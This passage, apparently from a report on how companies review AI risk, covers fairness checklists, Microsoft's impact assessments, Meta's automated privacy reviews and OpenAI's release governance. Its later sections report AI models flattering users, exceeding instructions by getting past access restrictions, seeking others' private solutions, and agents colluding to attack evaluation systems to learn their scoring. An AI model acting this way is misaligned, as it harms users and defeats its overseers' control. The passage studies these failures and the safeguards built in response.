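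Adapting the checklist was useful in itself because it made people discuss fairness early. A data science manager in healthcare gave the example of whether to include race or gender in a model. The team had agreed at the start that it needed this information to measure whether the model affected groups differently, and people could refer to that conversation when the question came up again. A company that gives every team a finished checklist saves them some work but probably loses part of this benefit.

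### What 161 studies found

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common these problems are. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people in companies who work on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and related concerns. The researchers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. The review appeared in August 2026 and covers peer-reviewed work up to August 2025.

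The studies rely mostly on people describing their own work, and 106 use interviews as their main method. Only nine of the studies include participants from Asia. Most concern older kinds of machine learning, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but also have some stake in it.

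Deng and colleagues find that practice has become more routine. In the early studies, teams tended to test for unfair results only if an individual insisted or after bad publicity. In studies published since 2023, many practitioners describe regular testing procedures and dedicated jobs, and some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the later studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. Companies with well-run programmes may also be more willing to give researchers access. One study avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but this change in attitudes may not have changed what their companies did.

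More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give this work lower priority than building and launching AI systems. The count alone isn't conclusive, since people in most departments would say they need more staff, but the details are more persuasive. Practitioners describe having to fit their tests into a product team's schedule, with time for only a superficial look at bias. Some studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it. The shortage is worse at startups.

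Many practitioners fear that their reviews will turn into box-ticking, where a team completes the form without thinking about the risk. Deng and colleagues link box-ticking to a lack of time and money, though they don't count how many papers report it. It also happens when people don't understand the tests. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

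Two fairness measures can give conflicting results for the same tool. In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in the first group and 40 in the second, and selects all the qualified applicants and only them. Equal opportunity compares how often the tool selects qualified people from each group, and here the rate is 100% for both. Disparate impact compares the overall selection rates, which gives 40% ÷ 60%, or about 0.67. This is below the 0.8 that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb, so the tool would be flagged. The team should choose its measure, like its pass mark, before it sees the results, and write down the reason for its choice at that time.

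Box-ticking is also hard for managers to detect, because a carelessly completed form still counts as complete. A manager could take 20 finished assessments and check what each one changed in the product. If none of them changed anything, either the products were unusually safe or the teams were completing the assessments only as a formality. This check would take a day or two and be more informative than a completion rate.

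The other widespread complaint is that the tools are too general. More than 100 papers report that guidelines, checklists and software don't fit the product, the industry or the stage of development. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives in the US and Europe, companies struggled to apply guidelines from large technology firms, mainly because the guidelines weren't tied to particular steps in building a system. Fairness software usually examines a model's predictions, which is little help to a team still choosing its data. It is also usually designed for models that sort things into categories, so a chatbot team can't use it to check whether the bot is manipulating people.

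Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so researchers know much about what practitioners think of these routines but very little about whether the routines reduce harm. If teams that use a checklist release safer products, the reason may be the checklist, or it may be that careful teams are more likely to adopt one. Researchers also don't know which parts of the routines are worth the time. If most of the benefit comes from one early meeting, for example, a company could drop much of the paperwork.

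A large company could test whether a checklist reduces serious faults by introducing it to product teams in random order, as Norwegian hospitals did with their departments. Before the second group started using it, outside testers who didn't know which teams had the checklist would look for serious faults in everyone's products. Suppose they found them in 40% of products without the checklist and 20% of products with it. With 30 teams in each group, the difference would be 12 faulty products against six, which could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 80 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Few companies have 160 AI product teams, though the largest might, and several smaller companies could run a trial together.

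### Microsoft's company-wide review

A company can at least settle who decides by making one process compulsory. Microsoft did this with its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for teams that build AI systems. The second version, which Microsoft made public in June 2022, has 17 goals with required steps under each. The first goal is to assess the system's impact.

The team usually completes an impact assessment form while it is still deciding what the product should do. It describes the system's purpose and intended uses, who could benefit from or be harmed by each use, and what would happen if the system failed or someone misused it. The team then writes down how it plans to reduce each harm. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts. The team must update it at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

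Microsoft requires a further review for systems it classes as "sensitive uses". These are systems that could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team must report them to the Office of Responsible AI, a central group outside the product teams, whose reviewers can set requirements beyond those in the Standard.

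A tool that files job applications by date and department would probably need only the ordinary assessment. If the team later adds a feature that ranks applicants by predicted performance, the tool can affect who gets a job, and the team has to report it. But the central reviewers depend on the team to recognise this, and a team that thinks of ranking as a better kind of filing may never contact them. The retailer's tiering had the same weakness and needed the same outside check.

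In one published case, a sensitive-uses review changed how Microsoft offered Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic voice that closely resembles a particular person's. The technology can be used in entertainment and to help people who are losing their speech, but it can also be used for fraud. After the review, Microsoft limited which customers could have it, published rules on acceptable uses, and added technical checks that the speaker had taken part in making the voice. A product team working alone would have had little incentive to turn customers away.

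In 2020 academic researchers found that speech recognition systems from five large companies, including Microsoft, made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not covered enough of the variety in how people speak. Its 2022 Standard requires teams to check how well a system works for different demographic groups where this is a concern.

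Microsoft said in its 2024 transparency report that its sensitive-uses team had received more than 900 cases since July 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Nearly 70% of the 2023 cases involved generative AI, as did 77% of the 2024 cases, according to the company's 2025 report. So teams do use the process, including for generative AI products. The number of cases in which reviewers changed or stopped a product would be a better sign of whether the process works than the number of cases submitted.

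A central team that receives six cases a week can have experienced people review each one. A company with far more cases needs more reviewers, narrower criteria for which cases they must review, or automated questionnaires like those Meta has adopted.

### A template built around one use

Microsoft's form partly addresses the complaint about generality by including separate questions for each intended use. In 2024 Edyta Bogucka and colleagues went further with a template for impact assessment reports. They designed it over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, drawing on the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

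The template describes a particular use of an AI system, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Software that transcribes meetings may do little damage if it only helps absent colleagues catch up. But if a manager uses the transcripts to score how much each employee contributes, someone who speaks quietly or has an unfamiliar accent could lose a promotion. A general report on the transcription model's accuracy might not mention this use or its effect on promotions.

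Bogucka and colleagues used the template to write a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts then evaluated the report. According to Deng and colleagues, the template won praise for meeting the AI Act's requirements while remaining practical within existing development work. The test was small, with thirteen people judging whether one report contained the right information. Nobody compared the faults teams found when using the template with those they found without it.

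The participants could also imagine using the template during design, well before they needed a compliance report. That may be its most valuable use, because the team with the meeting assistant could then drop the scoring feature before any manager relied on it.

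## Meta: handing most reviews to software

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*. Microsoft's central team, by comparison, was receiving about six cases a week. Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviewing. Software now makes the first pass in most cases, and Meta and some of its current and former employees disagree about how much human judgment the process still involves.

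### The review the regulator required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has kept Meta under a privacy order since 2012, when the company was called Facebook. The agency had charged Facebook with letting outside developers see information that users had restricted to a limited audience. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this, but it agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. Those terms, in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), took effect in April 2020.

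The new order requires the company to carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that collects, uses or shares users' information. The company must record whether the reviewers approved the change, approved it with conditions or rejected it. It must write a fuller report on any change that carries a material risk, for instance because the change is aimed at minors or involves health data. That report must list the known safeguards the company decided against and give the reason for each. Few of the forms in the earlier cases require such a list, which is useful because it lets someone investigating a later accident see which safer design the team turned down.

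Every quarter a compliance officer sends these reports to the chief executive and an independent assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and must explain what evidence it relied on, including any sampling and testing. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC's fact sheet on the order. The company cannot remove its chief privacy officer for product unless a committee of independent directors agrees. JPMorgan's board adopted a similar rule for its chief risk officer after the London Whale losses.

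An earlier version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes how the routine worked at the end of 2023. Privacy experts from several departments looked at each project and decided what the team had to change before launch. If the team disagreed, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and, if they could not settle it, to Zuckerberg. A technical review then checked that the agreed safeguards were in the code. Meta was reviewing 1,200 items a month and had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, up from a few hundred at the end of 2019.

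Meta's staff also ran what the company calls integrity reviews, which covered matters such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. The FTC order does not require these reviews, so Meta had more freedom with them than with its privacy reviews. The order does use the word "integrity", but to mean protecting data from corruption or falsification.

The human routine also had problems. Protiviti, the consulting firm acting as assessor, reviewed the programme's first six months and reported in July 2021 that the main foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. In May 2023 the FTC cited that report in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* to argue that the programme was ineffective. It proposed to stop Meta from releasing anything new or modified until an assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. Meta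 (2024) replied that it had complied, and that a programme can have gaps without being ineffective. That seems fair for a programme only six months old, but the FTC blacked out the passage on privacy review in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how bad the gaps were. According to the case timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), the agency ruled in January 2025 that it had the authority to change the order.

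The same dispute involved a fault that a panel of experts would probably have missed. Messenger Kids is a chat app for children under 13, and Facebook promised parents that children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. From June 2018 to July 2019, a child using an Android device could start a group chat with several contacts, and the app did not check whether those contacts had approval to chat with each other. This happened before the 2020 order took effect, so it is not evidence about the reviews under that order. A reviewer reading the design would have found it sound, because the mistake was in the code. Software can test for that kind of mistake every time an engineer changes the app, which no committee could do. This is one of the better arguments for automating part of the work.

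### The 2025 change

In January 2024, Meta wrote in *Investing in Privacy* that it looked forward to relying less on manual processes. The larger change became public in May 2025, when NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta had been introducing the new system through April and May.

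A product team now begins by completing a questionnaire. In most cases it gets an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which identifies the areas of risk and lists the requirements the team has to meet. The team builds the product, confirms it has met them, and launches. People no longer review projects by default, but they do if a project involves new risks or the team asks for their opinion. According to NPR, the product team decides whether its project gets a human review.

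Under the old routine, risk assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Their approval was a gate in the sense used for the furniture retailer. For most changes, a list of conditions and the team's statement that it has met them have replaced that gate.

Suppose an Instagram team wants to suggest new accounts to follow based on shared hobbies. The questionnaire asks whether the change affects who can contact minors. The team thinks of its project as an improvement to search, so it answers no. The system returns four requirements about storing and deleting data, which the team meets. Three weeks later, Instagram is suggesting 14-year-old skateboarders to adults who follow skateboarding pages. The system applied its rules correctly, but to a wrong answer that the team gave in good faith. An experienced youth-safety reviewer would probably have asked about this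 risk within minutes. Microsoft's sensitive-uses process also depends on teams to recognise risky features, but Microsoft requires reviewers to approve even an ordinary assessment before development starts.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an online discussion with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system only applied rules that people had written in advance, such as rules on deleting data. By his account, people deal with any issue the system flags and any area the rules do not cover. He said the system would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and he expected it to expand to accessibility and copyright later.

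If Sherman is right, the system is less alarming than a language model deciding by itself whether a feature is safe for children. People can read a written rule, argue about it and correct it. But his account doesn't solve the problem with the skateboarders, since the rules can only use information from the team and its documents.

Meta also told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no human had assessed. This is compatible with a 90% target if about nine in ten changes are low-risk, which may well be true, since many of the 1,800 monthly items are presumably small adjustments. However, the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and integrity, where low-risk changes are harder to recognise.

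Critics worried mainly about incentives. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching more products with less opposition would cause more harm. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously.

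These were predictions, and Krieger had left three years before the change. He also thought the reviews could be streamlined. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time and that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, checked by humans. Meta now describes privacy as a core part of how it evaluates its engineering teams. That would help with Krieger's concern about incentives if privacy counts enough relative to launching on time.

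The plan treated the European Union differently. An internal announcement said that decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. EU law places stricter duties on large platforms, and NPR suggested that these duties might partly shield European users from the change.

### Staff cuts and results

On October 23, 2025, Meta told employees in its risk organisation that it was eliminating some of their jobs because technology could now do the routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, citing Business Insider). *Meta layoffs* (The Week, 2025), citing The New York Times, put the number at more than 100 and said most of those leaving reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. The cut was small relative to the 3,000 people who worked on privacy at the end of 2023, but many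 of them were engineers and operations staff, so the share of reviewers who left could be much larger.

Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the programme, told staff in a memo that the automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". He gave a fuller public account in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026). AI now fills in parts of the intake forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems before testing begins. Protti describes manual processes as "the fallback". He writes that in most cases AI does a first pass, while experts double-check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases.

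Having AI fill in the forms could reduce the weakness in the skateboarding example. If the system detects from the design documents that the suggestions include teenagers' accounts, the review depends less on the team's own view of the project. But a busy team may accept a nearly complete form without reading it properly. Meta could measure which happens more often by comparing the pre-filled answers with the finished products.

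Protti says the results are "clear" and the outcomes "dramatically better", but he gives no error rate, count of harmful changes before and after the switch, or findings from the audits that Meta mentioned to NPR. He also does not say what share of the first passes an expert checks. The critics were largely wrong about the system if experts check nearly all of them, but his account and NPR's describe much the same process if experts check one in 20.

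The average number of reviews per month rose from 1,200 in January 2024 to 1,400 in January 2025 (Meta, 2025), and later to 1,800. Some of the increase may come from a wider scope, since the latest figure counts risk reviews, which include more than privacy reviews. Handling more reviews with fewer reviewers shows that the software saves labour, but not whether it catches as many problems as human reviewers did.

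Meta has also been strengthening its checks after the review. It has turned its standards into hundreds of reusable requirements, such as deleting data within a set time when a user asks, and it continuously checks whether the technical solutions for them work. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies privacy controls at the point where Meta's systems access data. A check of this kind would keep working long after the team had completed its questionnaire. It suits rules that engineers can state exactly, such as a ban on using a phone number for advertising, better than questions such as whether a feature will make 14-year-olds miserable. Meta says that senior experts make the critical decisions for new products that its requirements may not cover, including some AI products. The company then turns those decisions into requirements for later products.

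The independent assessor may eventually provide better evidence. Its first report covered the six months to April 2021, and each later one covers two years, so the period that began as Meta was introducing the new system should end in April 2027. The public may see little of that report, because the FTC blacked out so much last time.

### What a 5% audit can find

A hypothetical company makes 10,000 product changes a year, and 200 of them carry a serious risk. Every team fills in a form, and the software sends the changes it flags to human reviewers. It flags 90% of the serious changes and mistakenly flags 8% of the other 9,800. The company then audits a random 5% of the changes the software did not flag. The table compares this form with a worse one that leads the software to flag only 70% of the serious changes.

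| | Form flags 90% of serious changes | Form flags 70% of serious changes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious changes sent to reviewers | 180 | 140 |
| Other changes sent to reviewers | 784 | 784 |
| Total human reviews | 964 | 924 |
| Serious changes that get through | 20 | 60 |
| Unflagged changes | 9,036 | 9,076 |
| Changes in the 5% audit | 452 | 454 |
| Serious changes the audit finds, on average | 1 | 3 |

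In both cases people review slightly less than 10% of the changes, about what Meta's plan implied. The software helps reviewers, who used to find one serious change in every 50 and now find one in every five or six. They also have about ten times as long to review each change.

The extra time might even make up for the changes the form misses. Suppose that reviewers checking all 10,000 changes catch 85% of the 200 serious ones and miss 30. With more time, they catch 95% of the serious changes that reach them. Using the better form, they catch 171 of the 180 that reach them, and 29 get through in total, one fewer than before. Using the worse form, they catch 133 of 140, and 67 get through. The result depends on how good the form is and on whether the company leaves its reviewers the extra time. If it dismisses nine-tenths of the reviewers, the rest will be as rushed as before.

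The audit is meant to show the company which form it has, but it does this badly. With the better form, it finds an average of one serious change a year, and none in more than a third of years. With the worse form, it finds an average of three, but one or none in about one year in five. A manager who learns that 452 checks turned up a single serious problem will probably be pleased, but could be running either form. These figures also assume that the auditors recognise every serious change they look at. To do that, they have to look at the product, because the form would show only that the skateboarding team answered no and that the software drew the right conclusion from that answer.

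The company could learn much more from the same number of checks by concentrating them where a mistake would matter most. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,036 unflagged changes affect minors, sensitive data or AI features, and 12 of the 20 missed risks are among them. If the auditors checked 400 of these 1,000 and 52 of the others, they would find about five serious changes on average. With the worse form, they would find about 14 if the same proportion of missed risks were in that group. Five and 14 are much easier to tell apart than one and three. The 52 checks elsewhere are still worth doing, because the company may be wrong about where its risks are.

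The company could also test the forms on 100 old changes that turned out to carry serious risks. Product staff who never worked on those changes would fill in the questionnaire from the original design documents, with the outcomes removed. The better form should flag about 90 of the changes and the worse one about 70, a difference that random variation would rarely obscure. The test takes perhaps two weeks, but it covers only the kinds of risk the company has already discovered, and staff who know they are being tested may answer more carefully than they would the day before a launch.

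The company should also trace every incident back to the questionnaire to see what the team answered and why the software let the change through. This takes very little work, but it happens only after somebody has been harmed. An audit after launch has the same weakness unless the auditor can switch the feature off. If people in Meta's Irish office still review features that software has cleared in the United States, Meta can also count how often they object, which most companies cannot do.

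### A written standard that was wrong

All of these audits assume that the company's rules are right. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 2025) showed how wrong that assumption can be. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot behaviour Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

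The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They allowed remarks on how attractive a child was but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added a disclaimer.

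The document was detailed. It distinguished between three kinds of request for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift, and for one of them it suggested supplying a picture of the singer holding an enormous fish. Its worked examples of awkward cases made both the good and the bad rules easy to apply.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. After Reuters sent its questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that such conversations should never have been allowed, that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had asked about.

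If the examples contradicted Meta's own policies, the approvers either did not compare the two or noticed the conflict and approved the examples anyway. Reuters does not establish which. With 200 pages to approve, each department may have checked mainly its own subject and trusted the others to check the rest. The standards may also reflect habits from moderating users' posts. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. After years of deciding which posts to leave up, Meta might have missed that difference.

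*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the privacy group EPIC, connects the chatbot rules with the automation of risk review. EPIC argues that reviewers need to understand who will use a product and who will be affected, and that AI can neither do this accurately nor overcome flawed policies. The point about flawed policies is the stronger one. People wrote and approved the chatbot standards, so the episode is poor evidence that human review would have protected children, but it does show how an automated system could go wrong by following a bad rule. If a requirement tells teams to follow the content standards, the software will pass every chatbot that follows them, and an audit that compares its decisions with the requirements will find no errors. Human reviewers applying the same rule might occasionally have objected. Automation has an advantage once someone finds the mistake, because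 the company can correct the rule in one place and recheck every product that relied on it.

Meta could have found this mistake with fairly little effort. A language model can compare a 200-page standard with the company's other policies in an afternoon and list the apparent contradictions for a person to judge. The company could also have given 50 of the permitted examples to child-safety specialists outside the teams that wrote the document and asked which ones they would refuse to defend. This would apply independent challenge to a rule instead of a product, and it works only if the specialists can get a rule suspended while the company considers their objection. Outsiders have not been able to check the corrected standards in this way because Meta declined to give Reuters the new version.

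## OpenAI: a release review that had to move earlier

Meta turned to software because it has so many changes to review. OpenAI releases few enough models that its senior staff can consider each one. For years they did this mainly just before a model's public release. In 2026, however, unreleased OpenAI models acted several times on systems outside the company. OpenAI has since added reviews before training continues and before its own staff start using a model for work.

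### Who decides on a release

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's frontier safety framework. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which by OpenAI's definition kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

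Each kind of ability has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training produce a known biological weapon. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented danger, for example by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended computer systems when given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

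Before a release, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, with warning levels that staff set in advance. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper evidence such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

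If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

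The Safety Advisory Group has expertise but cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster". This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible and stops the group from delaying a model indefinitely by asking for more tests. But a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to object too often, and the framework does not give members the kind of protection that JPMorgan's chief risk officer has.

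Employees provide a modest check because they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. A chief executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect some staff to find out.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

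### The written justification and the lighter checks

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document sorts abilities into three risk tiers, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons the top two closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. It adds tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, but has no tiers for it yet. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the older document's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

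The most useful addition is a written justification. When OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Suppose a model is good at finding security flaws, and OpenAI accepts the risk because only 200 vetted companies can use it. If a sales team later proposes to offer the model to everyone, the justification shows that the company needs a new review.

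Smaller changes to a model can get a lighter review. Under the Preparedness Framework, an incremental update needs the full process only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Under the newer document, OpenAI may from time to time run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the model report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The exemption for unchanged capabilities could miss a new use that makes a model riskier, as with the bank's branch-staffing forecasts. OpenAI has a separate trigger for such uses, but it works only if somebody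 notices them.

### An update that passed its tests

The weakness of light review for small updates was already apparent in April 2025. Nine days after OpenAI published the current framework, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some users posted conversations in which it praised them for stopping their medication.

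According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), the update had done well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. It had also done well in A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and did not specifically identify flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

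The numbers were favourable, but a few people were uneasy about the update. The company chose to launch it and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were particularly poor evidence here because they measured, in effect, whether users liked the updated model. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being agreed with. A model that had learned to please users was bound to do well on these tests. Only the expert testers judged it by a different standard.

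OpenAI finished the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Being able to restore an old version within a day is a valuable safeguard, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many had talked to the flattering version over the weekend.

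OpenAI then changed its review rules. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to build evaluations for flattery, and to let some users volunteer to try updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

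Letting testers' doubts block a launch is the most important of these changes. It lets open-ended judgment count alongside the pass marks, as the practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' study wanted for fairness. It will only work if the decision-maker is willing to delay a popular update because two testers dislike it and cannot fully explain why. The Preparedness Framework does not help with this kind of problem, because a flattering chatbot falls far short of its definition of severe harm.

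### A test in India that skipped the gate

GPT-4o at least went through a review, but an earlier model allegedly reached users without one. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a former OpenAI researcher's allegation that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. GPT-4 had not yet been released to the public.

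Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company looked again and confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although the board approved them later.

The board could not stop tests it had not heard about. The people who ran them may have considered them too small to count as a release, which is a common way to miss a trigger. A company can avoid that argument by defining the trigger as the first time anyone outside the company gets answers from the model, however few people are involved. Approval afterwards was no substitute, because users had already been talking to the model. Microsoft's mistaken denial also suggests that no record of the tests was easy to find. A recorded exception, with a reason and an owner, would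 have solved that problem even if the companies had still gone ahead with the tests.

### Failures before release

In 2026 OpenAI faced a different problem, which was harm from models it was not yet proposing to release. In May it announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods and had given access to a limited number of staff.

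OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, reports that the model then behaved in unwanted ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. On one task, it was instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model did so by getting past restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

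Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, so tests designed for short tasks gave a fair picture of them. The new model kept trying. Its individual steps could also look acceptable when the whole sequence was not, so a reviewer approving one action at a time could easily miss the problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model. The company turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model further, and added monitoring that covers a whole session and can pause the session. Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

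This is encouraging, but replaying failures mostly shows whether the company has fixed the problems it already knows about. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model does not always attempt the same thing in a replay. The strongest point in the company's favour is that it started with few users and could withdraw the model. If it had gone straight from evaluations to a public release, it would have learned about these failures from its customers.

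Two weeks before OpenAI published that account, its staff had begun responding to a much more serious incident. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's models broke into parts of the company's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes OpenAI's investigation, in which the company called the incident a "warning shot". The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

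A review before release would therefore never have taken place for that model. It would also have come too late to cover the evaluation itself. Companies run evaluations of dangerous abilities to produce the evidence that reviewers need, but OpenAI had to review whether the test was safe before running it, without the results.

Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored rather than at stealing the answers. A reviewer who had approved a test of one agent would have had little idea what hundreds might do together.

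California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is relevant to that claim because the company had already written in April 2025 that a model with strong cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might bypass its safeguards and compromise its ability to track every other risk. The framework required protection against misbehaving models before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High threshold for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether a large evaluation counted as a deployment. If staff thought it did not, the company had foreseen the danger but had not required protection in the situation where it arose.

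### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and is scored on its attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

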